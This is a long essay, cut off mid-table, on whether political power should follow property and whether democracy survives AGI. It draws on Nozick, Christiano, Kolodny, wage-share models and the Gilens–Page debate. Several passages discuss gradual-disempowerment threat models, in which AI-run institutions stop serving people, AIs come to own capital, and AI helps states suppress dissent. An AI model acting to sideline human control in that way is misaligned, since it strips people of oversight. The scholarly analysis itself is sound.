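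One objection is that knowing how to reach a goal does not qualify anyone to choose it. As Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out, experts do not necessarily understand other people's interests or want to advance them. Experts can still influence a decision by persuading voters. The philosopher David Estlund adds that being right does not give someone authority over others. A doctor usually knows better than a patient, but still needs the patient's permission to operate.

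Tests would also favour groups with better schooling, and so shift power towards their interests. Brennan has a good answer, which is to let everyone vote, have them take a quiz and describe their circumstances, and then estimate statistically how the same population would have voted if it had been well informed. Rich and poor would then count equally. But whoever wrote the quiz and chose the statistical model would have great power, and the losing side would have reason to suspect them.

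Whatever the merits of these schemes, they do not support property weighting. An heir does not learn anything about public policy by inheriting.

### Entitlement to what one owns

The libertarian case for property-based influence rests on how owners came to hold their property, not on their being wise or having more at stake. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argues that people are entitled to what they justly acquired when nobody owned it, and to what they received by voluntary transfer from someone entitled to it. He allows only one other source of entitlement, the repair of past injustice. Whether a distribution is just therefore depends on its history, not on how equal it is.

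Many people believe that those whom a decision seriously affects have a right to a say in it. Nozick argues against this with a series of examples. If four men propose to a woman, her choice affects them all, but they have no right to vote on it. The musicians in Arturo Toscanini's orchestra depended on him for their income, but they had no right to a say in whether he retired. If you lend some people your bus for a year and they come to rely on it, you may still take it back. Nozick doubts that anything important is left to vote on once we set aside decisions that someone has a right to make alone and actions that are forbidden because they violate rights.

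If this is right, someone who justly owns nine-tenths of the world's resources may decide what happens to them, but it does not follow that this person should have nine-tenths of the votes on how other people live. Nozick's argument supports owners' control over their own shares. It counts against a parliament of shareholders as much as against any other parliament with power over people who never agreed to it.

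It also does little to support present shares. Much of the world's property has a history of conquest, slavery or fraud. Nozick says that without a proper account of how to repair past injustice, nobody can use his theory to condemn a particular scheme of transfer payments, unless it is clear that no such repair is due. He suggests that a society with little historical information might do best to make its worst-off group as well off as possible, though he admits that this example may be implausible. He adds that past injustices might be so great that a more extensive state is necessary for a time.

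A policy of keeping everyone's fraction of the world's resources constant would also conflict with Nozick's theory, because it would have to undo the effects of gifts, bad investments and inheritances. Owning a billionth of what people own today doesn't give anyone a claim to a billionth of the resources that nobody owns yet, such as most of the universe. On Nozick's view, people would have to acquire those resources by some just process, without leaving others worse off.

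The examples of the suitors and the bus are also persuasive partly because the people affected have alternatives. The musicians can look for other jobs, though probably worse ones. If a few people owned everything that others needed to live, their private decisions would govern everyone else. Nozick builds on John Locke's theory of property and notes that Locke gave people in extreme need a right to some of their neighbours' surplus. That right would entitle them to food, but it would not give them a say in the decisions that govern them.

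### Nozick's story of Demoktesis

Nozick also tells a satirical story in which people with property rights arrive at one person, one vote through voluntary trades. He calls the result "demoktesis", meaning ownership by the people.

It begins in a society with a minimal state, which only protects people from force, theft and fraud. Some people who want more money sell shares in themselves. Different shares might give buyers a say in which occupation the seller tries, which drugs they may take, what part of their income goes to various purposes, or whether they must fight in a war. Buyers first treat this as a joke but later see that such rights are useful.

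Some sellers find that one owner or a small group has bought nearly all the rights they sold. They feel oppressed, though Nozick says that because their position arose from voluntary exchanges, it is not unjust. New sellers therefore limit how many shares anyone may hold. Ownership gradually spreads until almost everyone has a few shares in almost everyone else, and people spend much of their time at shareholder meetings, voting on personal matters such as one another's hairstyles. Eventually they hold a convention to trade shares, and after three days each person owns exactly one share in every right over every person, including themselves. A single meeting can then make general rules for everyone, with one vote for each person.

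Attendance soon becomes so unwieldy that only people who hold at least 100,000 votes, mostly as other people's proxies, may come.

Young people join by a similar trade. In a society of 1,000, a newcomer divides ownership of herself into 1,000 shares, hands them all over, and receives one share in each of the 1,000 people, including herself. The shares she receives add up to one whole person, which is what she gave up. A few people refuse to sign. The others tell them they may leave for Mars, where no settlement has lasted more than six months.

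Nozick wanted to show what a modern democratic state looks like when its powers are described as ownership. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), the story is an allegory of how state power expands, not a defence of selling oneself into slavery. Nozick did not think the story justified actual democracies. He argues that a story that relies on everyone's consent cannot make real people's institutions just if some of those people would refuse.

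The story does show that respect for property does not by itself require votes in proportion to wealth. People could start with full rights over themselves and their goods, trade freely, and end up with equal votes. The votes are equal because people trade rights over themselves, and each person starts out owning exactly one person, however much land or money they have.

But nothing in the story guarantees that ending. The swap is even only if shares in different people are worth the same. The right to tax a billionaire is worth far more than the right to tax someone with nothing, so a billionaire who bargained hard would demand more than one share in everybody else. The same rules would also have allowed trading to stop while small groups controlled other people's lives. Nozick himself criticises Locke in a similar way, saying that people should be uncomfortable holding a theory that avoids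 domination only by luck.

### Equal standing and having no superior

Arguments for equal votes usually start from the idea that people matter equally. *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making* quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl's judgement that all human beings are "of intrinsically equal worth". Equal worth alone does not establish equal votes, since parents can value their children equally without letting them vote on bedtime. The argument needs a further premise connecting equal worth with an equal say among adults.

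The philosopher Thomas Christiano (not Paul Christiano, who is associated with the strategy-stealing argument) bases the case for equal votes on people's need to see that their society treats them as equals. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), he argues that everyone tends to understand their own interests better than other people's, and to mistake what suits them for what is just. People with less say must therefore live in a world shaped around other people's biased views. Because citizens disagree about which laws are just, no law can show all of them that they count equally, but an equal vote can because anyone can check it. Weighting votes by property publicly ranks some people's judgement and interests below others'.

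Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that equal votes do not give equal consideration to people's interests when their stakes differ, because many people with little at stake can outvote a few with a great deal at stake. Christiano's best defence is that citizens of one state share so many institutions for so long that their overall stakes are about equal, even if their stakes in a single law are not. This is plausible for a country, though less so for a permanent minority that loses on nearly every issue. Even where stakes are unequal, this does not support weighting votes by property, because stakes do not generally increase with wealth.

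Niko Kolodny, in *Rule Over None* (2014), bases the case for democracy on people's objection to having a superior. If one person has more power over another than the other has over them, and the weaker one cannot easily escape, the two do not stand as equals, even if the stronger one is kind. Citizens cannot avoid living under laws, but if all have an equal opportunity to influence those laws, nobody is subject to another individual. Under property-weighted voting, people would be subject to laws that anyone richer had more influence over than they did.

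Nozick's "Tale of the Slave" is the best-known challenge to this view. In it, you are the slave of a brutal master, who gradually becomes kinder, lets you work for wages elsewhere, and takes only three-sevenths of your pay. The master then hands over all these powers to his 10,000 other slaves, who decide by vote what everyone, including you, must pay and may do. They let you speak in their discussions, then agree to count your vote if they are tied, and finally count it with the rest, though it still matters only in a tie. Nozick asks at which step this stopped being the tale of a slave.

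Kolodny can answer that by the end, none of the 10,000 has more power over you than you have over them. Nozick's account of demoktesis partly supports this. He says that spreading the shares essentially ends the domination of one person by another identifiable person or small group, but that the total power others hold over each individual is as great as before. Equal votes do not reduce that total, and people need personal rights to protect them from a majority. Kolodny's argument leaves another gap, since a government that made every decision by tossing a coin would give nobody a superior but would also give nobody any influence.

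### Disagreement and self-protection

Coin tossing looks worse once people's opinions matter as well as their status. Guerrero's *Power Inversion Democracy* describes people who disagree about what to do. They could go their separate ways, or refuse to act until everyone agrees, but either way they would often lose the benefits of acting together. Someone then suggests a vote in which each person counts equally.

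Jeremy Waldron argues in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that majority voting with equal votes is the respectful way to settle disagreements about justice. Honest and thoughtful people disagree about justice, including who should own what, so a society cannot simply tell them to follow the correct theory. Majority voting gives each person's view as much weight as possible without giving anyone else's less. A coin toss would also treat people equally, but it ignores what they think. Property weighting does count people's opinions, but it weights them by what each person owns, which has nothing to do with whether the opinions are good.

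People also disagree about how to decide. An owner who sincerely believes that votes should follow property could object that equal voting takes sides against that view. Waldron accepts that disagreement extends to procedures, and a society cannot escape this by voting on how to vote, because it would need a procedure for that vote too. But he can reply that equal voting lets the owner argue for a different system on the same terms as everyone else, while a property-weighted system denies those terms to poor people who argue against it. This gives equality an advantage as a starting point, but it will not persuade someone who never accepted that people's opinions deserve equal respect.

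A more practical reason to give people votes is that rulers neglect those who have none. Mill observed that rulers must consider voters' wishes but can choose whether to consider anyone else's, and are usually too busy to. He also thought it unjust to make people pay, fight and obey without asking their consent, and hoped that taking part in politics would educate them.

Mill did not apply this argument consistently. He would have let only taxpayers elect an assembly that votes on taxes, though he wanted even the poorest to pay a small direct tax so that this would exclude nobody. He would also have barred anyone who had received poor relief in the previous five years from voting, because he thought people who could not support themselves had no right to help themselves to other people's money. In an economy where AGI did nearly all the work and most people lived on public payments, that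 rule could disqualify most of humanity, who would also have the most to lose from a change in the payments.

To be protected, people need only enough voting power to make rulers pay attention, which is why Mill could defend extra votes for the educated. But if the world voted by wealth and each of the four wealth groups described earlier voted as a bloc, the poorer half could never change a result, and a ruler could safely ignore it. The argument from protection therefore rules out weighting votes by anything close to present wealth, but allows smaller departures from equality. It also gives the rich a claim to some protection, though courts and constitutional limits can provide it without extra votes.

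### When money influences equal votes

All these arguments concern the formal rules for counting votes. A society could keep one person, one vote and still let wealthy people decide most of what voters hear and whom they can vote for.

In 1987, Ronald Dworkin distinguished political impact from political influence. A person's impact is the difference they can make alone, by voting. Their influence also includes the difference they can make by persuading or leading others. If two citizens have one vote each but one of them owns a television network, they have equal impact but unequal influence.

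Dworkin supported equal impact, with some exceptions, but rejected equal influence as an ideal. An admired campaigner has more influence than a neighbour who never talks about politics, and making their influence equal would mean silencing the campaigner or forcing people to listen to the neighbour. He argued that when a rich person's influence seems unfair, the real complaint is usually that they should not be so much richer. In a society that had divided its resources fairly, as in his clamshell auction, differences in influence would come from people's interests, efforts and abilities, and would be much less troubling.

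Owners can't use Dworkin's argument to defend the influence that comes with today's fortunes, because it assumes that the distribution is already fair. It also does little for everyone else until the distribution is fair. If money gives owners influence over property laws, they can use that influence to prevent the redistribution that the argument depends on.

John Rawls, by contrast, thought that a just society had to protect politics from inequalities of wealth directly. He accepted that most freedoms, such as the freedom to travel, are worth more to people with more money. He treated political freedoms differently because people use them to compete for the same offices and public attention, so one citizen's gain in influence is often another's loss. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he called for guaranteeing their "fair value", which means that people with similar abilities and motivation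 should have roughly the same chance to influence policy and hold office, whatever their wealth. Public funding of campaigns and limits on private donations could help. Rawls also favoured spreading property widely, which suggests he did not expect campaign rules to be enough.

Nozick responds that rich people want political power because governments can hand out economic benefits. Giving the state more functions so that it can resist them makes it "a more valuable prize". A minimal state would have few benefits to hand out, so fewer people would try to buy influence over it.

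This is a serious point about subsidies and tariffs, but a weaker one about who owns what, because even a minimal state has to define and enforce property rights and decide what to do about property stolen in the past. If people were about to divide up resources far greater than everything they own today, control over those rules would be the most valuable prize. Shrinking the state also does not limit the power that owners exercise without it. Rainborough told the Putney meeting that he had known rich men turn poor men out of their homes.

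Michael Walzer is concerned more with what money can buy than with how much of it people have. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), he argues that each good's meaning in a society determines how people should distribute it. Medical care should go to the sick, prizes to the best performers, and political power to people who can persuade their fellow citizens. A rich person may have a bigger boat without wronging anyone, but may not use money to buy a judge, an office or someone else's vote.

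One of Walzer's examples is Pullman, Illinois, a town near Chicago that the railway-carriage manufacturer George Pullman built in the 1880s. Pullman's company owned the houses, shops and public buildings, and its managers ran the town. Nozick holds that people who move to a private town on justly acquired land have no right to a say in how it is run unless the owner's rules give them one. Walzer thinks Pullman was governing the residents, and that owning the buildings gave him no right to do so.

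Walzer's method has a weakness, because it relies on what goods mean to the people who share them. The Swedish parliament in 1862 understood local government as belonging to those who paid for it. If most Swedes had agreed, Walzer would have struggled to explain why landowners were wrong to use their extra votes. Kolodny and Christiano can object to such a system even if everyone in it thinks it is normal.

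Keeping money out of politics is also hard when owning things is already a way to govern. Bans on vote-buying and bribery would not stop someone who controlled most of the world's machine labour from deciding where people lived and what they could produce. To treat this owner as Walzer treats Pullman, a society would have to give the people who depended on the machines a say in how the owner used them.

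## Whether fixed resource shares turn self-government into plutocracy

Suppose AGI arrives, each person keeps exactly their present fraction of the world's wealth, and every democracy keeps one person, one vote. On paper, nobody has lost any political standing. Many people still worry that wealth would end up deciding what voters decide now, even if no law weighted votes by property. Their argument has five steps:

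1. Ordinary people's political power rests partly on the fact that governments and employers need their labour and cooperation.
2. AGI makes that labour cheap to replace.
3. Wealth can then buy most of the capacity to produce, persuade and coerce.
4. Wealth stays as unequally divided as it is now.
5. So wealth decides collective questions, even though everyone still has a vote.

A small calculation shows how people could lose power while their share of wealth stayed the same. Suppose a group's influence is a weighted average of its share of the population and its share of wealth:

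influence = (1 − *λ*) × population share + *λ* × wealth share

The number *λ* measures how much political influence depends on property, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely). Votes, labour and military service are spread fairly evenly, so *λ* is lower when they matter more. The table uses the World Inequality Lab's wealth shares, 2 percent for the poorer half of adults and 37 percent for the richest 1 percent.

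| Share of influence | *λ* = 0.25 | *λ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer half of adults | 38% | 14% |
| Richest 1 percent | 10% | 28% |

Wealth shares are the same in both columns. Both values of *λ* are invented, and real influence is more complicated, but most of the disagreement about the five steps is about whether AGI would raise *λ* and by how much.

### Why elites shared power

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) gives the best-known theory of how ordinary people's leverage won them the vote. In their model, a rich elite rules a poorer majority that can sometimes threaten revolution, for instance after a lost war. The majority doesn't trust a promise to share wealth, because the elite will have no reason to keep it once the danger passes. Extending the vote makes the promise believable by giving the majority power over future policy.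 If the elite would lose little enough by repressing the majority, it does that instead.

Trammell and Patel write in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that industry matters to this argument because factories gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organise. AGI would reverse both conditions, since strikers could no longer halt production and repression would not need soldiers who might refuse to shoot. The model also allows for coups, which the rich attempt when they would lose less by seizing power than by living under democracy.

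Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states need their people not only to work and serve in the military, but also to pay taxes and obey the law without constant coercion. Even a totalitarian state needs people to run its security services. The need for educated workers and motivated soldiers gave rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed after about two generations.

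They also point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. These governments tax their citizens little and can use this income to keep the army and the elite loyal, so they can ignore everyone else. Norway is an exception, but it was a democracy long before it found oil. Citizens' leverage may therefore matter more for winning the vote than for keeping it.

Other scholars doubt that elites extended the vote mainly out of fear. In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) argue that much of the British elite stood to gain from reform, because a larger electorate pushed politicians to win votes with public goods such as sanitation rather than favours. In *Inequality and Regime Change*, Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman (2012) found conflict over distribution in just over half of the transitions to democracy between 1980 and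 2000, and found that it drove less than a third of the reversals to autocracy.

These findings count against the claim that democracy cannot outlast the need for workers. They count less against the weaker claim that labour is one of several supports for popular power, and the five-step argument starts from only this weaker claim. But if labour is a minor support, losing it would raise *λ* only a little.

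### Machines that need no workers

The capital share is the part of total income that goes to owners of assets rather than workers. Trammell and Patel report that it has historically been between 20 and 40 percent in developed countries, though it has recently reached 44 percent in American businesses outside farming. Whether AGI would push it towards 100 percent depends on how well machines can replace people.

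In a standard textbook model, the ratio of capital income to labour income is *c*(*K*/*L*)^*ρ*, where *K* is the amount of capital, *L* is the amount of labour, *c* is a constant, and *ρ* reflects how easily capital and labour can replace each other. If *ρ* is negative, each is useful mostly in combination with the other. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so adding hammers makes each one less valuable and makes workers relatively scarcer. If *ρ* is positive, machines stay useful however many there are.

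Suppose capital owners now receive a third of all income, and capital per worker grows a hundredfold. If *ρ* is −0.5, their share falls to about 5 percent. If *ρ* is 0.5, it rises to 83 percent, or to 98 percent if capital per worker grows ten-thousandfold instead.

The historical evidence favours a negative *ρ*. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been a good substitute for labour in the United States. They use this against the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that the rich pull ever further ahead by accumulating capital. They think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future, because advanced AI and robots would make *ρ* positive. Past data cannot confirm that forecast, which depends on machines becoming able to do nearly everything.

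Machines could do "nearly everything" while people kept some jobs. Trammell and Patel define full automation as a state in which capital is abundant and machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People might still pay to watch human athletes, but the capital share would approach 100 percent as long as most spending did not shift to such things. But if even a few important services still needed people, spending could shift towards them as everything else got cheaper, and labour's share of income might rise.

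The pace of automation matters too. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough. If there is a limit to how complex a task people can do, and machines reach it, wages collapse. They can collapse even earlier if automation outruns investment in new machines.

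However, wages are an imperfect guide to political leverage. Trammell and Patel say that wages might be very high even under full automation, but a well-paid violinist can't disrupt essential services by going on strike. A few thousand irreplaceable engineers might have enormous leverage while earning a tiny share of total income. Workers lose their leverage when employers and governments can easily do without them, which could happen before or after the capital share approaches 100 percent.

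### Who would own the machines

Trammell and Patel put the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If wages disappeared and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income coefficient would rise to about 0.75. The highest income coefficient they report for any country in any year is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

But people don't all own the same mix of assets. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, mostly their own homes, and a modest house in Kansas City contributes nothing to an automated economy. Company shares would gain more, and their ownership is far more concentrated. The richest 1 percent of Americans own 54 percent of the publicly traded shares held by households, and the poorer half own 1 percent. An AI boom could therefore make wealth more unequal even before anyone saved or inherited anything.

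Trammell and Patel list four conditions under which inequality would then settle down:

- Everyone faces the same tax rate.
- Nobody suffers a shock to their wealth.
- Everyone saves the same fraction of their income.
- Everyone earns the same rate of return.

These conditions would also keep personal shares fixed once all income came from assets. Trammell and Patel suggest that the income Gini might then settle at something like 0.95.

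They doubt the last two conditions, because the rich usually save more and have access to better investments. Private companies, which are mostly closed to small investors, held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent today. If the richest tenth own three-quarters of all wealth and their fortunes grow by 20 percent a year while everyone else's grow by 15 percent, the richest tenth will own 96 percent after fifty years.

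Scott Alexander's essay *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* presents and then questions the opposite view, that if everyone has an equally good AI adviser, everyone earns the same return and the distribution of wealth stays fixed. Equal advice does not guarantee equal returns, since an adviser cannot get a client with $500 into a deal open only to billionaires. But AI could pool small savings cheaply, which would narrow the gap in returns.

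Some forces might spread wealth out. Fortunes shrink when owners divide them among many children. Alexander also imagines a basic income of $50,000 a year at a time when investments grow a thousandfold annually. Someone who invested half of the first payment would have $25 million a year later. A billionaire whose investments grew at the same rate would still be far richer, but people who start with nothing could build wealth if they receive an income and can invest it.

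In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, Jan Kulveit objects that AIs will probably end up owning the capital because they will understand new kinds of assets better than people do. The human share would then fall to roughly zero. If he is right, people would not keep their resource shares, so rich people could not use theirs to rule.

The claim that wealth stays as unequal as now is therefore better read as an assumption than a forecast. It is a fairly generous assumption for the five-step argument, since Trammell and Patel expect wealth to become more concentrated without redistribution. Voters could tax large fortunes, but only if they still had the power to do so.

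### Whether policy already follows the rich

If money already decided most policy under equal votes, plutocracy under AGI would only extend an existing pattern. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is the most famous evidence that it does. The paper uses survey questions about 1,779 proposed changes to American policy between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, Gilens had estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, recorded where 43 interest groups stood, and checked whether the change happened within four years.

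Gilens and Page then estimated how well each group's preferences predicted the outcome in a model that included all the groups. With preferences measured on a scale from 0 to 1, the coefficient was 0.76 for people at the 90th percentile, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for people in the middle. By these estimates, the average citizen's preferences made almost no difference.

That conclusion is less alarming than it sounds, because rich and middle-income Americans usually want the same policies. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When do the Rich Win?* that majorities of the two groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals. On the other 185, the rich got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

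The rich had some advantage in getting new policies adopted. When most of them supported a change that most of the middle opposed, it was adopted 37 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent when the positions were reversed. The poor did worse than either group, mainly because the middle and the rich blocked many policies that the poor wanted.

Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, raises a more technical problem with Gilens's earlier work. To separate the influence of rich and poor, Gilens had looked only at the 723 proposals on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Support among people at the 90th percentile of income predicted whether these proposals passed (coefficient 0.46), while support among people at the 10th percentile did not (0.02).

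Enns shows that the 723 proposals combine two sets with different success rates. Proposals that the rich liked more than the poor did were more likely to pass at any given level of support than proposals that the poor liked more, but they tended to have less support from the poor. Within each set, proposals with more support from the poor were more likely to pass. This relationship disappeared in the combined data because proposals with little support from the poor passed surprisingly often and those with a lot passed surprisingly rarely, an example of Simpson's paradox.

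To test the explanation, Enns simulated a country whose policies responded equally to rich and poor. Applied to the simulated data, Gilens's method gave coefficients of 0.49 for the rich and −0.01 for the poor, almost exactly what Gilens had found in the real data. After a correction for the difference between the two sets, the real data gave 0.31 for the rich and 0.33 for the poor.

However, this does not show that rich and poor Americans have equal influence. When Enns simulated a country that ignored the poor completely, policy still appeared to respond to both groups, even with a corrected method. Their opinions are too similar to tell from these data which group the government is following. Enns also argues that Gilens and Page's 2014 results depend heavily on an uncertain estimate of measurement error. When Enns treated the public as a single group, policy responded to both the public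 and business lobbies, with no statistically significant difference between them.

None of these studies measures the influence of the very rich, so they cannot show whether billionaires govern America. A family at the 90th percentile had an income of about $155,000 in 2022, which two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together. Enns notes that some political networks of the superrich can require yearly donations larger than that family's income, and he thinks the superrich probably do have undue influence.

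Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that policy ends up about where it would if politicians represented the middle class and ignored the affluent. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that people need more from democracy than agreement with those who have influence. He also stressed that the affluent were twice as likely as the middle class to see policies they strongly favoured adopted. Enns answered in *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015) that this comparison used only 5.1 percent of the proposals, and that giving the middle class the same success rate would have changed about 20 outcomes, or 1.1 percent of the total.

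Enns describes American policy in those decades more accurately, but Gilens's objection matters more for a world with AGI. Today, people at the 90th percentile and people in the middle both live mainly on wages, pay similar kinds of taxes and send their children to similar schools. If wages disappeared, people in the middle could no longer count on wanting what the rich wanted, because people with large investments and people without them would disagree about how much of the machines' output each group should receive, which would be the most important question in politics.

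Evidence from other countries also suggests a modest advantage for the rich. Elkjær and Klitgaard's *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* reviewed 1,163 estimates from 25 studies and found that, overall, outcomes were closer to the preferences of the rich. The results vary considerably between studies and statistical models, and some studies find no advantage. WEALTHPOL's *What Do We Know About the Link Between Affluence and Political Responsiveness?* mentions one in which redistributive policy reflects middle-class preferences better than those of the rich or the poor.

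### What a larger fortune could buy

Most of this research compares income groups in ordinary electorates, where the differences are tiny compared with those between a billionaire and a pensioner. If AGI greatly increased what money could do, past results might be a poor guide. Considering persuasion, production and force separately helps, because money buys some of them more easily than others.

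Money probably has diminishing returns in persuasion. A voter who has seen an advertisement forty times is unlikely to change their mind the next time, and spending by opposing donors partly cancels out. AI could also make good campaign material cheap enough for poor candidates to afford. But someone who owned the AI systems that most people asked for news and advice might influence what voters believed without paying for a campaign.

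Some evidence suggests that more inequality does not automatically give the rich more influence. In *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, Persson and Sundell (2023) compared how well policy matched the preferences of rich and poor across many countries. They also tested whether the rich did better where inequality was high, campaign finance rules were missing, few workers belonged to unions, or few people voted. According to PoliticsHome's *The professor will see you now*, none of these made any difference.

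This result is awkward for both sides. If inequality doesn't increase the political advantage of the rich, making fortunes more important might not lead to plutocracy, but the kind of protection Rawls wanted for political freedoms may not work if campaign finance rules don't reduce that advantage. The study's measure of policy may also be too coarse to detect the effects of such rules. A limit on donations could stop a billionaire from buying a particular favour without changing how closely policy as a whole matches the opinions of the richest tenth.

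Owning production gives people influence even if they never make a political donation. Governments already worry that companies will move abroad, and skilled workers are one of the main reasons companies stay. Trammell and Patel point out that robot factories could go almost anywhere, including places with hardly any people. A government that displeased a few large owners might lose much of its economy, so it would have a strong reason to consult them first.

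Force is the hardest form of power to buy, at least while states function. Most governments do not let even the richest citizens keep private armies. Trammell and Ho (2026) worry in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that the wealthiest could use self-replicating drones to gain undue influence, but a government could have drones too. Alexander thinks a government might control so many AIs that nobody could overthrow it, or that power might be divided among so many companies that no coalition would be strong enough to try. In either case, "normal democratic rules" could continue.

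Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people could keep some power even after their labour stopped mattering, because the ability to cause destruction is also a source of power. AI may make it easier for many people to do serious damage, for instance with engineered viruses. Trammell and Patel hope that, with imagination, a society could give everyone enough of this destructive power to demand a say without endangering the world. They compare this to how people who no longer got fit at work began going to the gym rather than bringing back physical labour.

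Kulveit finds this unconvincing because biological weapons endanger people far more than they endanger a state that runs on machines. If ordinary people could threaten the state, it would also have a reason to reduce their number or confine them. Kulveit also expects AI to help governments spot dissent before it becomes organised. These are strong objections to relying on threats of violence, and a society in which everyone threatened everyone else would in any case be a poor substitute for self-government.

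### Votes without leverage

Even if people lost their leverage, officials might still obey election results. Trammell and Ho point out that essentially every developed country makes large payments to people whose labour employers don't value highly, including many disabled and elderly people. They see no law of nature requiring such payments to end when most people are in that position.

Trammell and Ho also explain how a group of rich people could keep paying taxes without pressure from the poor. Today, if one rich citizen cheats on their taxes, the others in effect organise against that person by paying the taxes that fund the courts. Each keeps paying because the others would punish anyone who stopped. They admit that one would hope for a stronger guarantee. By the same logic, wealthy robot owners could make charitable gifts a condition of doing business with one another, but nobody suggests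 relying on that.

Democracies do not abandon people who stop working, as their treatment of pensioners shows. But pensioners vote in countries where most other adults still work, and those workers have ageing parents and expect to grow old themselves. If almost nobody worked, such alliances between those who pay and those who receive would be weaker, because the owners who paid for everyone else would not expect to need the payments one day.

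Kulveit and colleagues think that elections could survive while deciding less and less. Politicians might rely on AI systems to work out which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Citizens would struggle to criticise decisions they could not understand. Oversight boards might still meet but be unable to control the systems that carried out policy. Protests would matter less to a state that could predict and prevent them, and such a state would lose less by taking away civil liberties.

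This account supports the claim that voters would lose power but does not show that the rich would gain it. In an oil state, the people who benefit are usually those who control the government, and they may be able to imprison a billionaire or seize a company. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a stranger outcome, in which institutions run by AI stop serving any group of people. Unless something ties officials to property owners, fixed resource shares could end in dictatorship or rule by machines.

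Taxation might provide that tie. Dorrell reports that taxes on employment supplied just over 67 percent of US government revenue in 2024 and 46 percent in the UK. If wages collapsed, governments would have to raise most of their revenue from capital, perhaps from a few very large companies. Dorrell warns that governments might then respond to a narrower group of corporate interests. If states have historically given a voice to the people whose taxes they needed, they might then give one to the owners of those companies.

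Whether that happened would depend on how easily owners could refuse to pay. An owner who can move a factory abroad is in a much stronger position to bargain with a tax collector than one whose machines are stuck in a country where the government commands the only army.

People also have time to act while they still have leverage. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike for nearly five months and won limits on the use of AI in scriptwriting. American dockworkers later failed to get a total ban on automated equipment, but won protection against fully automated machines. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume technological progress continues without interruption while people lose power. Voters and unions might interrupt that progress.

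Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies that insist on human workers may lose to those that don't, and that countries face similar pressure from their rivals. This is a better argument against a ban on automation in one industry or country than against laws that protect voters' control of the government. A country can automate its factories and still require human judges, public accounts and limits on political spending. Such laws would be easier to pass while a general strike was still a serious threat.

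### Which steps hold up

The claim that people's power rests partly on their labour has good support, since governments need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, but how much it does so is uncertain. The claim that AGI makes labour cheap to replace is close to true by definition. It would be false only if the remaining human work were indispensable or if machines stayed expensive.

Present inequality is well documented, and without redistribution it would probably grow. The weakest step in the argument is the claim that wealth would then buy most persuasion and force. Studies of existing democracies mostly find that the well-off have a small political advantage, and they provide little evidence about billionaires. The machines' owners would have great economic power, but they could turn it into political power only if the state let them or depended on them.

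Wealth might therefore decide collective questions, but this has not been established. The more modest claim that fixed resource shares would not preserve the current distribution of political power is much better supported. Most people would lose an important means of making officials respect their votes, and whether owners, officials or AI systems gained from that would depend on who controlled the state when it happened.

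## Whether equal votes would leave resource shares fixed

If elections still determined policy after AGI arrived, people with large fortunes would have the opposite worry: most people own less than the average, so a majority could vote to tax wealth and share out the proceeds equally. Unequal shares can stay fixed under equal votes only if something limits what the majority may decide or the majority chooses not to redistribute.

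If a government takes 5 percent of everyone's wealth and spends it on courts and defence, each person still owns the same fraction of the remaining private wealth. Shares change if the government returns the money in different proportions, for instance as equal payments. So a constitution that kept shares fixed could allow taxes, but it would have to forbid most ways of using them to make poorer people richer.

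### How much tax a majority would choose

*A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (Meltzer and Richard, 1981) contains the best-known model of how much a majority would redistribute. In the model, everyone pays the same fraction of their earnings in tax and receives the same payment. Voters know that higher taxes make people work less, which limits how much tax they want. The voter with the median income decides the rate, because half of the others want a higher one and half want a lower one. That voter chooses a rate of zero if they earn the average or more, and the rate that produces the largest payment if they do not work at all.

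Their model has no capital, but a simplified version works for wealth. Suppose everyone pays a fraction *t* of what they own, and some of the money goes to waste because people hide assets, move them abroad or save less. Let the waste per person be half of *t*² times mean wealth, so that it is slight at low rates and grows quickly. If the mean is *m*, someone who owns *w* ends up with

(1 − *t*)*w* + *tm* − ½*t*²*m*

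The first term is what they keep, and the rest is the equal payment. Raising the rate by one point costs them 1 percent of *w* and adds about 1 percent of (1 − *t*)*m* to the payment. They gain from a higher rate until (1 − *t*)*m* falls to *w*, so their preferred rate is 1 − *w*/*m*. Anyone whose *w* is at or above the mean *m* prefers no tax.

Majority votes on how to divide wealth can cycle, but here people vote on a single rate, *t*, and each person likes a rate less the further it is from their favourite. By Black's median voter theorem, the majority therefore chooses the median voter's favourite rate, *t* = 1 − median/mean.

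Suppose five people own 90, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The mean is 20 and the median is 3, so they choose a rate of 85 percent.

| Wealth before | Favourite rate | Wealth after an 85% tax | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0% | 23.3 | 36% |
| 4 | 80% | 10.4 | 16% |
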